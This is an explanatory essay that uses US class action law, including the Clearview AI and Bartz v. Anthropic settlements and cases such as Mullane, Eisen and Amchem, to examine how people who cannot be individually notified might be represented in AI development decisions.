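# Representing people who cannot be individually notified in AI development decisions

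## Who cannot be told, and how one person comes to stand for many

Clearview AI is an American company that runs a search engine for faces. Its software copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and turns each face into measurements that a computer can compare. A customer, now a government agency or one of its contractors, uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the source pages. The collection held about three billion images in early 2020 and about ten billion by October 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025). Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now puts it above 70 billion. Clearview does not know whose faces these are, so when the court had to decide whether a settlement could end those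 people's legal claims against the company, nobody could write to them.

Many AI developers train systems on material by and about millions of people, and the systems also affect others who have never used them. Hardly any of these people take part in decisions about how the systems are developed. Courts have faced a version of this problem for centuries, because they sometimes have to decide when one person may speak for others, and legally bind them, without their knowledge. American law has the fullest set of rules, and English and European law differ from it at several points.

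### Four kinds of absence

Some absent people have names and addresses that can be found, at a price. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, writers sued the company that makes the Claude models for downloading pirated books to use in AI training. The parties settled for $1.5 billion, and a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, as the Authors Guild reported in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Books have title pages, so the lawyers could draw up a list of 482,460 works. By April the owners had claimed for 440,490 of them, or 91.3 per cent, according to Silicon Canals. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 works, under 0.4 per cent of the list. People like these don't know about the matter at first, but paying to notify them by letter lets them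 claim, leave or complain.

The people in Clearview's database also lack knowledge, but spending more on postage would not fix that. They also lack an easy way out. They had a legal right to leave the settlement, but that right is useful only to people who know they are covered. The settlement covered anyone who had lived in the United States since 1 July 2017 and whose face is or was in the database, and people reading that description cannot tell whether it applies to them. Getting out of the database is awkward as well. Under an earlier settlement, Illinois residents could ask Clearview to block search results that showed them, but the form required them to upload a photograph of themselves first. The company had extended the programme to twelve states by 2025.

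A third kind of person may be easy to identify but unaware that anything has happened to her. Buyers of voice assistants agreed to recordings that would supposedly improve the service. Years later they learned that human contractors had been listening, sometimes to intimate conversations that the devices had recorded by accident. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) uses the episode to show how responsibility is spread between a company and its contractors, but the episode also shows why notice can fail even when everyone affected can be reached. A letter about a lawsuit would have meant little to a customer who did not suspect that a stranger had heard her. She also has no voice in the bargaining, because the people who already know of their injuries hire the lawyers and negotiate the terms, which tend to follow their interests. Lawyers call someone in her position a future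 claimant, a term that also covers people who have been exposed to a danger but are not yet ill.

People not yet born do not exist, so they also lack everything else on the list. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that consent given today may permit AI-generated likenesses that last for decades or even centuries, and that nobody can now judge how those will affect reputation, privacy and dignity. A synthetic voice built from a living woman's recordings could outlast her, and her grandchildren would have to live with whatever its operators made it say. No one can notify grandchildren who have not been born, and it is hard to say what would give anyone the authority to represent them.

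One person can fall under several of these headings. A man in Clearview's database is nameless to the company, and he may also be at risk of a false match that leads police to his door. He will not know that he is one of the few people falsely matched until it happens. The district court cited the American Civil Liberties Union for the finding that face recognition misidentifies Black people and other people of colour more often than white people.

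### Why asking each person fails

The ordinary way to respect people's choices is to ask them. The modern practice of consent developed in medicine, where valid consent requires adequate information, a voluntary choice and a patient able to decide. Pistilli and Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that this model fails for AI in three ways.

They call the first the scope problem. People cannot consent to a use of their data that they have not heard of, and Clearview, which told nobody, is one of their examples. Even someone who has heard cannot foresee what a generative system will produce. A voice actor may agree to narrate audiobooks, and the same trained model could then imitate her endorsing a politician. The second is a problem of time. Consent should be revocable, but data that has shaped a model's parameters is very hard to remove, and "machine unlearning" methods, which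 try to remove the influence of chosen records, still work poorly at scale. They call the third the autonomy trap. By agreeing, a person may help to build a system that later narrows her own choices, as when a lender's algorithm trained on financial histories classifies her as a bad risk.

This argument is conceptual, with no measurements behind it, and its parts support different conclusions. Replacing individual consent with representation can help when millions of people have not heard about a decision, or when nobody knows their names, because a representative can be told and can answer for them. It does not help when nobody can foresee the uses, since a lawyer acting for ten million people is no better able to predict what a model will do in five years than any one of them.

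### A class action from complaint to appeal

A lawsuit normally binds only the people named in it. The class action is the main American exception. *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), an introduction written by the Congressional Research Service for the US Congress, explains that a class action lets one or more people sue for themselves and for a larger group who say nothing and may not know they have a claim. This is especially useful when each person's injury is small. If a company costs each of a million people thirty dollars, none of them will hire a lawyer, and the company keeps the money unless somebody can sue for all of them.

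The US Constitution guarantees due process, which means that no American court or official may take away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure, ordinarily including notice and a chance to be heard. A legal claim counts as property, so a court that ends the claims of people who never appeared must ensure that a representative without serious conflicts of interest stood in for them. In most cases about money, those people must also be given notice reasonably calculated to reach them and a right to leave the case.

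The case begins when the class representatives, also called named plaintiffs, file a complaint on behalf of a group they describe. Everyone else who fits the description is an absent class member. The first federal suit against Clearview came on 22 January 2020, four days after *The New York Times* published an exposé of the company. A judicial panel eventually gathered eleven such cases before one judge in Illinois.

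The judge must then decide whether to certify the class, that is, to let the case go forward on everyone's behalf. Rule 23(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2021), sets four tests. The class must be too large for all its members to join the suit individually; courts often treat forty members as enough. The members must share at least one question of law or fact, and the answer should matter to all their claims. The representatives' claims must be typical of the rest. And the representatives must "fairly and adequately protect the interests of the class", which means neither they nor their lawyers may have a serious conflict of interest with the people they bind. A judge who certifies a class also appoints class counsel, the lawyers who represent the whole class.

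Judges can pass quickly over the first three tests. In the Clearview case, the district court found the class numerous enough because it expected 65,000 to 125,000 members. That range was the estimate of how many people would file valid claims, and elsewhere in the same opinion the judge described a class that included most people in the country. The error did not affect the result, since either figure easily passes the test, but it shows how easily a court can mistake the people who respond for everyone who is bound.

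Part (b) of the rule determines whether members may leave the class. They may not leave a mandatory class, which courts use when one outcome has to hold for everybody, for instance when many people have claims on a fund too small to pay them all, or when plaintiffs in a civil rights case want an order that stops a practice affecting the whole group. The judge may order notice but doesn't have to. An opt-out class includes every member who does not ask to leave, and it is the usual form for claims about money. For this form, the judge must also find that the common questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives, and must order notice. The opt-out class for damages dates from 1966, and the Supreme Court has called it the rule's "most adventuresome" innovation. It is adventuresome because it counts people who do nothing as having stayed in.

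Class members must receive the best notice practicable in the circumstances, including an individual message to everyone who can be identified with reasonable effort. The notice must explain in plain language what the case is about, who belongs to the class, how to leave it, and what happens to those who stay. Clearview's class had to be notified through advertising instead of letters.

Most class actions end in a settlement, and often, as with Clearview, the parties agree on terms first and then ask the judge to certify the class only for the settlement. By then the defendant also wants the class certified, so it no longer contests the four tests. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it offered the class the value of a 23 per cent stake in the company, about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation. In return, the members would surrender their legal claims in a release.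 In *In re Clearview AI*, the federal appeals court opinion that later reviewed the deal, Hamilton (2026) observes that defendants who settle "expect to buy peace". A release may therefore cover claims that arise from the same facts but were never mentioned in the complaint, so absent members can lose rights that no lawyer argued for on their behalf.

Because of that danger, a judge must approve the settlement. The judge conducts a preliminary review, orders notice, receives objections and then holds a fairness hearing to decide whether the settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Under the current rule, the judge considers how well the representatives and lawyers served the class, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the risks of a trial, and whether the settlement treats members equitably relative to one another. The Congressional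 Research Service notes that class counsel usually earn nothing if they lose, which tempts them to accept a poor settlement that pays their fees. Since both sides are now asking for approval, Hamilton describes the judge as in effect a fiduciary to the class, someone with a legal duty to put its members' interests first.

A member who objected and lost can appeal. Two members of the Clearview class did, with lawyers from an advocacy group. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* describes their complaint that members might receive nothing and that the deal in effect made them endorse the business they had called unlawful. The appeals court did not accept that the terms themselves ruled out approval, but it cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026 and sent the case back because nobody had represented solely the people outside four favoured states, who stood to get the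 smallest shares. In *Bartz* the approval came a week later, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) records that appeals also followed. Once a judgment in an opt-out class becomes final, it binds everyone who did not leave, whether the class won or lost.

### Past claims and future decisions

Nearly all of this procedure deals with things that have already happened. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the *Bartz* release covers the taking of books up to 25 August 2025 but not future training or anything the models produce. In the Clearview case, several objectors cared more about the future than about money. "I want the bad behavior to be stopped," one of them wrote to the judge. The district court answered that it could decide only whether the settlement was a fair price for the claims, not whether Clearview's past, present or future conduct violated constitutional privacy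 rights. Hamilton took the same position on appeal and left regulation of the business to "the political branches".

Courts do sometimes govern future conduct. In 2022 Clearview settled a separate suit by the ACLU and accepted a permanent order that keeps private companies out of its database except as Illinois privacy law allows. But that order came from a dispute over an existing practice, with a defendant in court and a statute by which to judge the practice.

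A developer deciding which data to train on, or whether to release a model, has none of this. Nobody has filed a complaint, and the facts a judge would weigh, such as who was hurt and how badly, do not exist yet. Regulators may set limits in some places, but within those limits no one certifies that the people consulted are fit to speak for the absent, and no objector can appeal. Something like an opt-out is at least imaginable for data, because a developer can leave one author's books out of a training set. But a developer cannot release a model to the world and spare one person the consequences. In that respect deployment is closer to the mandatory class, where members cannot opt out and the quality of the representative has to make up for that.

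Mistakes are also harder to undo. The appeals court threw out the Clearview settlement almost sixteen months after the district court had approved it, and the absent members got their claims back. But a developer that discovers sixteen months after training that it listened to the wrong people already has a finished model, and, as Pistilli and Trevelin found, removing anyone's data from it is very difficult.

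## Notice when names and addresses are unknown

The Clearview settlement used advertisements instead of letters because nobody knew where to send letters. American courts accept this substitute within limits set by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a dispute over bank trusts.

### A pooled fund and a newspaper

In a trust, one party, the trustee, manages money for others, the beneficiaries. By the 1940s small trusts had become too expensive for banks to run one at a time, so New York, like about thirty other states, let a bank invest their money in a single pool. Every few years the bank had to submit its accounts to a court. Once a judge approved them, no beneficiary could sue over how the bank had managed the pool in that period.

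Central Hanover Bank and Trust Company opened such a fund in January 1946 and asked a court to approve its first accounts in March 1947. By then 113 trusts had put in almost three million dollars. They had many beneficiaries, some of them outside New York, but the number was not recorded. The bank announced the court case in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks, as the statute required at a minimum. The notice gave the bank's name and address, the fund's name and starting date, and a list of the trusts, but it named no beneficiaries. When each trust first joined the fund, the bank had written to the beneficiaries it knew of and enclosed parts of the statute, but it did not write to them again about the accounts.

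The New York court appointed Kenneth Mullane as special guardian and attorney for all absent people, known or unknown, with an interest in the fund's income, and James Vaughan for those with an interest in its capital. No beneficiary came forward. Mullane argued that the court had no power to bind the people he represented because nobody had properly notified them of the case. Three New York courts ruled against him before the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

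The U.S. Supreme Court ruled partly in his favor. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, saw two ways the beneficiaries could lose property. Approval would end their right to hold the bank responsible for negligence, and the fund might have to pay for a pointless legal contest fought "in their names but without their knowledge". He weighed this against New York's interest in letting trustees settle their accounts for good, which would be impossible if somebody had to hand papers to every beneficiary in every state. Jackson therefore accepted less than personal delivery. The notice had to be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to tell people about the case and let them object, using a method that a person who really wanted to inform them might choose.

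In Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank, Justice Jackson doubted that a newspaper notice would reach the beneficiaries. Even a local reader would notice small type in the back pages only by luck, and a friend who saw it would not know whom to tell, because it named no beneficiaries. Courts had long accepted newspaper notice in disputes over land and ships, but an owner in those cases usually finds out when officials seize the property, or has left someone in charge who will tell him. In this case the bank was in charge, and its own conduct was under review.

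Jackson held that a newspaper notice was enough for beneficiaries whose interests or whereabouts the bank could not discover with due diligence. He conceded that it would probably never reach them, but nothing else was much more likely to. It was also enough for people whose interests were remote or uncertain, and for those the bank could have found only through investigations outside its ordinary business, because constant searching would have used up the savings that pooling was meant to produce. It was not enough for people whose names and addresses were on the bank's books, because the bank regularly sent them money and could send them a letter too.

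Some letters would still not reach the beneficiaries. Jackson accepted that risk because all the beneficiaries had the same interest in an honest trustee and an intact fund, so that "any objection sustained would inure to the benefit of all". If a bank has mismanaged a fund that belongs to a hundred people, one person who receives the letter can object and recover money for all of them.

This works only where the interests are alike. Suppose the complaint is that the bank invested too cautiously. Those who live on the fund's income may agree, while those waiting for its capital may prefer caution, and a letter that reaches only the first group does not protect the second. The New York court had appointed separate guardians for these two groups. The reasoning also depends on somebody receiving a letter. In Mullane, the known beneficiaries would now hear from the bank and could object for everyone,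 and the unknown ones also had a guardian who had already taken the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. When a whole class is anonymous, the only justification left for notice by publication is that no better method exists. In 1953, in a railroad bankruptcy case where a deadline for claims had appeared only in newspapers, the Court called publication "a poor, and sometimes a hopeless, substitute" for actual notice.

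### Ten cents a letter

The class action in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eisen v. Carlisle & Jacquelin* (1974) failed over who had to pay for the letters notifying class members. Eisen had traded shares on the New York Stock Exchange in odd lots (fewer than a hundred at a time). Two firms handled 99 per cent of these trades and added a charge of 12.5 or 25 cents a share. In 1966 he sued them for running a monopoly and overcharging. He stood to recover only $70, and no competent lawyer would take on an antitrust case for that, so he sued on behalf of everyone who had traded odd lots over about four years.

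The class had around six million members. The parties could find names and addresses for two million of them by matching brokers' computer records, and for another 250,000 from investment plans. Mailing notice to these people would cost $225,000, at ten cents a letter. The trial judge thought this was too much to demand so early and designed a plan that would cost $21,720. Letters would go to brokers and large banks, to about 2,000 frequent traders and to 5,000 others chosen at random, and newspaper advertisements would serve as notice for the rest. He ordered the defendants to pay 90 per cent of the cost because, after a preliminary hearing, he thought Eisen would probably win.

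A random sample fits Jackson's reasoning fairly well, because if everyone's interests are the same, 5,000 people are plenty to find an objector. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless rejected the plan, because the class action rule required individual notice to every member whom the parties could identify with reasonable effort. Unlike in Mullane's case, the letter was also meant to inform people that they could leave the class and keep their own claims. Notifying a sample was not enough for this, because one member's objection can protect the others, but each member has to opt out individually.

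Eisen replied that good representation made notice unnecessary. The court answered that the rule required both, and that his argument would mean nobody in the case needed notice. It also required him to pay for the notice, since nothing allowed it to be "tailored to fit the pocketbooks of particular plaintiffs". Eisen had $70 at stake and would have had to find $225,000, so the class action could not continue in the form he had brought it. The ruling protected 2.25 million people's right to choose whether to be in the lawsuit, but it also prevented that lawsuit from going ahead on their behalf. The nearly four million other class members would have been notified only through advertisements under either plan.

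### The current rule and the measure of reach

Rule 23(c)(2)(B) of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* still requires "individual notice to all members who can be identified through reasonable effort", the wording that decided the case against Eisen. According to Bloomberg Law's *Modern Notice Requirements Through the Lens of Eisen and Mullane*, many courts after *Eisen* took this to mean a first-class letter in every case and used electronic notice only as a supplement.

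An amendment that took effect in December 2018 added that notice may go by "United States mail, electronic means, or other appropriate means". As NCLC's *December 1 New Rules Alter Class Action Notices, Settlements, and Objections* explains, it gives none of these priority; judges and lawyers are supposed to pick whatever will work best for the particular class. In *Troubling Class Action Notice Trends are Impacting Potential Rule 23 Changes*, a notice expert with more than 25 years in the field urged the drafting committee to drop the change, arguing that first-class mail works better than anything except handing somebody the notice. Under GW Law's guidelines on the amendment, settlement websites and claim forms should be as easy to use as good commercial ones. The wording looks settled for now, since notice was not among the three class action topics on the October 2025 agenda of the Advisory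 Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which proposes amendments.

The rule does not set how many people a campaign must reach. Judges take a figure from the Federal Judicial Center's *Judges' Class Action Notice and Claims Process Checklist and Plain Language Guide* (2010), a booklet from the federal courts' research and education agency. The booklet treats a reach of 70 to 95 per cent as reasonable, where reach is the estimated share of the class exposed to a notice at least once. In one set of published decisions approving notice plans, the median reach was 87 per cent.

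According to the booklet, such figures should count a person who gets a letter and also sees an advertisement only once, and should exclude news coverage that might not happen. Its strongest warning is about online advertising, which the industry measures in impressions, the number of times an advertisement is displayed on a screen. Inflated audience figures are common, it says, and a campaign that relies entirely on banners and social networks will probably produce very low "reach, awareness, and claims". The booklet dates from 2010 and people now spend far more time online, so the warning about reach may be outdated, but the warning about claims has held up in at least one large case.

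### Two AI campaigns

The *Bartz* figures below come from the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), and the Clearview figures come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Copyright owners of 482,460 listed works | US residents since July 2017 whose faces are or were in the database |
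| Identities | Traceable through copyright and book-trade records | None held |
| Main form of notice | Letters and emails to 594,945 potential members | Online advertising, 372 million impressions |
| Estimated coverage | 99.5 per cent of works, leaving out undelivered messages | 70 per cent of US adults, 2.6 times each on average |
| Claims | 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent, by April 2026 | 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims expected |
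| Requests to leave | 350 valid requests, covering 1,802 works | 1,008 |
| Objections | 54 objections and comments | 16 |

The two coverage figures measure different things. The *Bartz* percentage counts works, and a work can have several owners, such as an author, a co-author and a publisher, so a book can count as covered even if one of its authors has heard nothing. Messages went out to 594,945 potential owners, and 506,194 of them (85 per cent) received one that did not bounce or come back. That is still a very good result, and it is within the Federal Judicial Center's range, whereas 99.5 per cent is above it.

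The *Bartz* claims total also kept growing. Class counsel's *Status Report* (Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, 2026) gives a final count of 449,731 works, or 93.2 per cent of the list. For comparison, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited an earlier case in which a judge called an 86 per cent claims rate "magnitudes above the average".

Nobody knows how many people were in the Clearview class. If it had 200 million members, which fits the judge's remark that it took in most of the country, the expected claims would come from between 0.03 and 0.06 per cent of them, or one person in every 1,600 to 3,100. Even if the class had only 50 million members, the rate would be at most 0.25 per cent. The judge mistakenly treated the expected claimants as the whole class, which hid this low rate by implying that every member would claim.

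Clearview's reach estimate, which came from Epiq, the company that ran the campaign, is also hard to reproduce. Reaching 70 per cent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States 2.6 times each would take about 470 million exposures. That is some 100 million more than the advertising impressions listed in the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. Epiq also sent a press release in English and Spanish to thousands of news outlets and websites, which may account for some of the difference, though the Federal Judicial Center tells judges not to count this sort of coverage. More advertisements may have run after 5 September 2024, when the court's tally ends, but any that ran after 20 September came too late for people who wanted to leave or object.

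The judge counted the small number of objections and exclusions in the settlement's favour, calling the opposition "remarkably low" given the size of the class and the press attention. But members who were happy with the deal had good reason to file a claim, since only claimants would share in the fund, and well over 99 per cent of the class did not file one. When almost nobody claims, leaves or objects, it is more likely that people never noticed the advertisement, did not think it was about them, or did not think it worth the trouble than that they approved of the settlement. In *Bartz*, where the owners of nine works in ten filed claims, the small number of exclusions is much better evidence that people accepted the terms.

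The two cases differed in what they offered as well as in how they gave notice. The *Bartz* letters went to people who could expect about $3,000 for each book, before fees and costs. Clearview's advertisements offered a share of a stake in a private company, whose value nobody could state. Some people who understood the Clearview offer must have decided it wasn't worth claiming.

A fixed fund also undermines Jackson's reasoning. One beneficiary's successful objection helps all of them, but each additional claim on a fixed sum leaves less for the others. Class counsel expected the first *Bartz* payment to be $2,203.56 a work. If the owners of every listed work had claimed, it would have been about $2,054. The 32,729 unclaimed works therefore raised everyone else's payment by about $150 a work, which gave the people best placed to press for a more thorough search a small financial reason not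 to. Anthropic had no stake either way, because unclaimed money does not go back to the company.

### A class built from a list

The *Bartz* campaign did well largely because the court had limited the class to people who could be found. A book counted only if it had an ISBN, the book trade's standard number, or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Finally, the book had to be on the Works List, and the court added a sentence to the class definition to remove any doubt about this.

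Each condition creates records that help identify people, since registrations name a claimant and book numbers lead to publishers. The settlement administrator, JND, combined these records with lists from more than 170 publishers and from writers' organisations, Amazon's commercial data and web searches. It then sent letters, emails and reminders, and bought advertisements that produced another 100 million impressions. JND put its expenses for the whole settlement, including claims handling, at about $15 million, or one per cent of the fund. For Eisen, the letters alone would have cost more than three thousand times his own stake.

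The definition left out many writers and publishers whose books Anthropic may have copied. Some had never registered their copyrights or had registered them too late, and some of the books had no identifying number. Federal employees were excluded regardless of what they had written. Several Italian publishing houses, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to widen the class or the list. The judge refused and struck objections from non-members because they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the matter before the court. She pointed out that they had lost nothing, because the settlement did not affect claims over works outside the list.

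Legally, the excluded owners need no say in the settlement because it does not bind them. In practice, though, the claims they kept are less valuable, because the conditions that made it possible to find the class members also selected the owners with the strongest claims. Timely registration lets an owner seek statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law that require no proof of loss. In *Bartz* these ranged from $200 to $150,000 a work. Owners who registered late generally have to prove what the copying cost them, and few lawyers will take such a case for one book.

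The members who did object were no more successful. Many said that $3,000 a book was too little, and the judge answered that they might have lost at trial. Others wanted Anthropic to adopt a licensing scheme, credit sources in its model's output, delete AI models or stop training on scanned books. She held that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it, though Anthropic did have to destroy the pirated files. She awarded the lawyers $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. No class member filed a timely appeal, according to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. The only two timely appeals came from law firms that the judge had left out of the fee award. The first payments, about 70 per cent of what each claimant is due, were to go out in the week of 23 November 2026, according to The Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

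Even this campaign missed people. One was Esquivel, a Spanish-speaking author who lives in Mexico. The deadline for leaving the settlement was 9 February 2026, and she heard about the settlement from a friend the next day. She told her nephew and co-author, Castells, who declared that he had never received the notice. They spoke to a lawyer on 12 February, and Castells sent his request to leave on 16 February. Esquivel had a stroke and could not send hers until 30 March. She told the court that she could not understand the notice and that nobody had provided a Spanish translation.

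The judge let both of them leave for "excusable neglect". She refused all the other late requests, including one sent on 30 June by Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills. JND had mailed him a full notice in December, a postcard in March and another notice in April, and none was returned. He had also asked his publisher about the settlement in April. The difference in treatment seems fair, but it depended on Esquivel having a friend who knew about the case and a lawyer who could present her story to a judge. An author in her position without either would have lost the same claims without the court ever knowing.

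### Whether anyone can notify a country

Three members of the Clearview class objected to the notice campaign. Kesselbrenner argued that nobody can give meaningful notice to a class that includes most of a country. Lee wrote that neither she nor four people she knew had seen any of the advertising, and that a letter should have gone to every address in the United States. De Leon said that people ignore banner advertisements and that these barely described the harm. De Leon also pointed out that the sponsored search results appeared only to people already searching for something related. Search engines displayed those results 23,714 times in six weeks, compared with the 372 million impressions.

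The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois replied that accepting Kesselbrenner's argument would end nationwide class actions, even though digital life connects people more closely than ever. The rule requires the parties to use a method reasonably calculated to reach class members, but not every member has to actually receive notice. The judge thought Lee's proposal was impracticable because the class was so large and Clearview had no addresses for the faces in its database.

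Clearview's lack of names and addresses is not a convincing answer to Lee, because a mailing to every address would not require the company's records. Cost would have been a better answer. At an assumed forty cents a card, writing to about 130 million American households would cost $52 million, roughly the estimated value of everything Clearview was offering. As for Kesselbrenner, the judge explained why the law should not treat notice as impossible but did not show that the campaign had informed people.

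Lee's small survey deserves more attention than it got. If the campaign reached 70 per cent of adults at random, the chance of missing all five people in her circle would be about one in 400. But five acquaintances are not a random sample, and someone who writes to a judge to complain about notice is not a typical class member. It is more likely that some of the five had the advertisement on their screens and took no notice of it, in which case both Epiq's estimate and Lee's letter could be accurate.

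There is another possible response to Kesselbrenner, and the Federal Judicial Center booklet contains it. If the settlement is too small to pay for telling a high percentage of the class, it advises, an opt-out class may not be appropriate. People who cannot be told would then keep their claims. The cost is that most would never use them, since few people will sue a company over a photograph they do not know it has. For Illinois residents, though, those claims were not trivial. The state's biometric privacy law allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one, so an Illinois resident who missed the advertisements could lose a claim worth a good deal more than the thirty dollars of the textbook class action. (The appeals court later cancelled the settlement because of how the class was represented.)

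### Seeing an advertisement and understanding it

Reach measures only whether the advertisement appears on a person's screen. She must then look at it, recognise that it concerns her, understand what she will lose by doing nothing, and act before the deadline. People drop out at every step. Clearview's 372 million impressions were expected to produce one claim for every 3,000 to 5,700 impressions.

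Recognition was the weakest step in that case. Nobody can check whether they are in Clearview's database without handing over a photograph, whereas an author can look up her own books on a list. In its booklet for judges, the Federal Judicial Center tells them to reconsider the class definition, or even whether to certify the class, if a well-written notice would still leave people unsure whether they are included. The Illinois judge cited the booklet for its 70 per cent standard but did not address whether people would be able to tell they were included when she approved the notice.

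Many notices are poorly written, although the rule has required plain, easily understood language since 2003. Bloomberg Law's *Majority of Class Action Publication Notices Fail to Satisfy Rule 23 Requirements* (2011) reports the finding in its title, drawing on work by the notice expert Shannon Wheatman and a specialist in legal writing. According to the Impact Fund's *Announcing the Launch of the Class Notice Project*, a 2019 study of settlements by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found higher claims rates where the notice told people prominently and in plain English that they could receive money. This is a correlation, and lawyers who write clear notices may also run better campaigns in other respects. But it fits the view, held by the notice expert who opposed the 2018 amendment, that how a message arrives and looks affects whether anybody responds.

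Direct, personal messages can confuse people too. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, described an email about the first *Bartz* payments. Claimants who agreed with the proposed split of the money didn't have to do anything, but the bold type covered only disputes and deadlines, so a reader could easily conclude that she had to act to get paid. Powers was a claimant who had followed the case closely enough to write about it several times, while a person who sees a banner about "biometric data" for two seconds has much less information.

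Clearview's own search results might have supplied part of a mailing list for the class. Many of the source pages they link to are presumably social media profiles with names on them, which Clearview could in principle have used to contact some of the people in its database. The court's discussion of notice does not consider this option. There is a good reason to hesitate over it, because Clearview would have had to run a face search on everyone in the database to notify them. Any developer with a large collection of unlabelled personal data faces a milder version of this choice between identifying people to notify them and leaving them unidentified. Under *Mullane* and Rule 23, the duty to write to people depends mostly on what a company already knows or could easily find out about them. Discarding names therefore protects people's privacy, but it also lowers the cost of extinguishing their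 claims, because the company may not have to write to each person.

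## Adequate representation when interests conflict

When few members of a class have heard about a case, the fairness of the result depends mostly on who represented them. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court set a minimum standard by holding that a court cannot bind people through a representative who wanted the opposite result.

### A neighbourhood agreement in Chicago

In the late 1920s, white property owners on Chicago's South Side signed an agreement to keep Black people from buying or living in homes in their neighbourhood. It would take effect only if the owners of 95 per cent of the street frontage signed. One owner later sued to enforce it on behalf of all the other owners, about 500 people. Both sides accepted that enough owners had signed, and an Illinois court ruled that the agreement was valid.

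Carl Hansberry, a Black businessman, bought a house in the area in 1937, and several neighbours went to court to remove his family. He argued that the agreement had never come into force. The trial judge found that owners of only about 54 per cent of the frontage had signed, but the Illinois courts still ruled against Hansberry. They reasoned that the first lawsuit had been a class suit for all the owners, so its finding, though false, also bound Hansberry as the new owner of one of the houses.

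The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. Justice Harlan Stone accepted that some members of a group can represent the rest when they all want the same thing from a court, but some of these owners wanted to enforce the agreement and others were free to resist it. The woman who brought the first case was trying to enforce it, so she could not have represented anyone who wanted to resist, least of all the kind of family the agreement was meant to keep out. Stone left open whether such agreements were lawful, and the Court did not bar judges from enforcing them until 1948.

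Few conflicts are that stark. Members of a modern class usually want money from the same defendant but disagree about how much each should get, or how soon.

### Asbestos and the people not yet ill

Asbestos, a mineral fibre once common in insulation, can cause disease as much as forty years after a person breathes it in. On 15 January 1993, a group of lawyers filed both a class action against twenty companies over their asbestos products and a settlement of it. The class included everyone who had been exposed to the products at work, or through a relative's work, and had not yet sued. Some of these people were already ill, but many others were healthy and might remain so. Nobody knew how many people were in the class. *Feasting While the Widow Weeps* (Koniak, 1995) reports that the trial judge put the number in the tens of thousands, while opponents of the settlement estimated 20 to 30 million.

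The terms favoured people who were already ill over those who might fall ill later. Raskolnikov (1998) recounts in *Is There a Future for Future Claimants After Amchem Products* that the payments would not rise with inflation. At 3 per cent inflation, a fixed payment loses 59 per cent of its buying power in thirty years. Only a few people a year could leave the settlement after becoming ill, and spouses lost their own claims without compensation. Koniak adds that the class's lawyers did not negotiate a way to revise the medical criteria as science advanced. Any of the companies could withdraw from the agreement, which bound class members permanently.

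The U.S. Supreme Court rejected an asbestos settlement in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), partly because class members' circumstances differed too much for common questions to outweigh individual ones, and partly because the members were not adequately represented. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg explained that people who are already ill want generous payments immediately, while people who have only been exposed to asbestos want a large, inflation-protected fund for future claims. The named plaintiffs included people from both groups, but each acted for the whole class rather than for one group. Ginsburg required a "structural assurance of fair and adequate representation", meaning that the negotiations must be set up so that somebody is responsible for each group. Otherwise, a judge who finds no inflation adjustment in the agreement cannot tell whether the healthy members traded it for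 something or had nobody negotiating for it.

Ginsburg also doubted that any notice to the healthy members could satisfy the rule or the Constitution, though she did not decide the point. Some did not know they had ever been near asbestos. Others knew but had little reason to study a legal notice about an illness they might never get.

In Koniak's account, Mervin Baylis began to feel ill in October 1993. Doctors diagnosed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, in early January 1994, and he found a specialist to treat him on 24 January, the last day for leaving the class. He had received no personal notice, and the judge refused his late request. Six months after approving the settlement, the judge also cancelled all of the roughly 235,000 valid requests to leave that people had sent on time. He found that lawyers opposed to the deal had misled people, and he required anyone who still wanted to leave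 to apply again.

### How far to divide a class

The obvious remedy is to divide the class into subclasses, each with its own representative and lawyer. The Supreme Court required this in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp.* (1999), another asbestos case. Fibreboard had agreed with a group of lawyers on a settlement of $1.535 billion, nearly all of it from two insurers. Class members could not opt out, on the theory that there was too little money to pay everyone in full. Justice David Souter found no proof of that beyond the parties' own agreement. The lower courts valued Fibreboard at $235 million, but it would have contributed only $500,000 of its own money.

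Souter identified two conflicts that called for separate lawyers. The first, also present in *Amchem*, was between people who were already ill and those who might become ill later, some of whom had not yet been born. The second was between workers exposed before and after 1959, when the insurance policy behind most of the money expired. A worker who handled Fibreboard's asbestos in 1958 had a claim that the insurer would have to pay, while one who started in 1960 could collect only from Fibreboard, so the earlier worker's claim was worth much more. Treating the two workers equally would not have resolved this conflict, because an equal split takes money from the person with the stronger claim, who also needs someone to argue for him.

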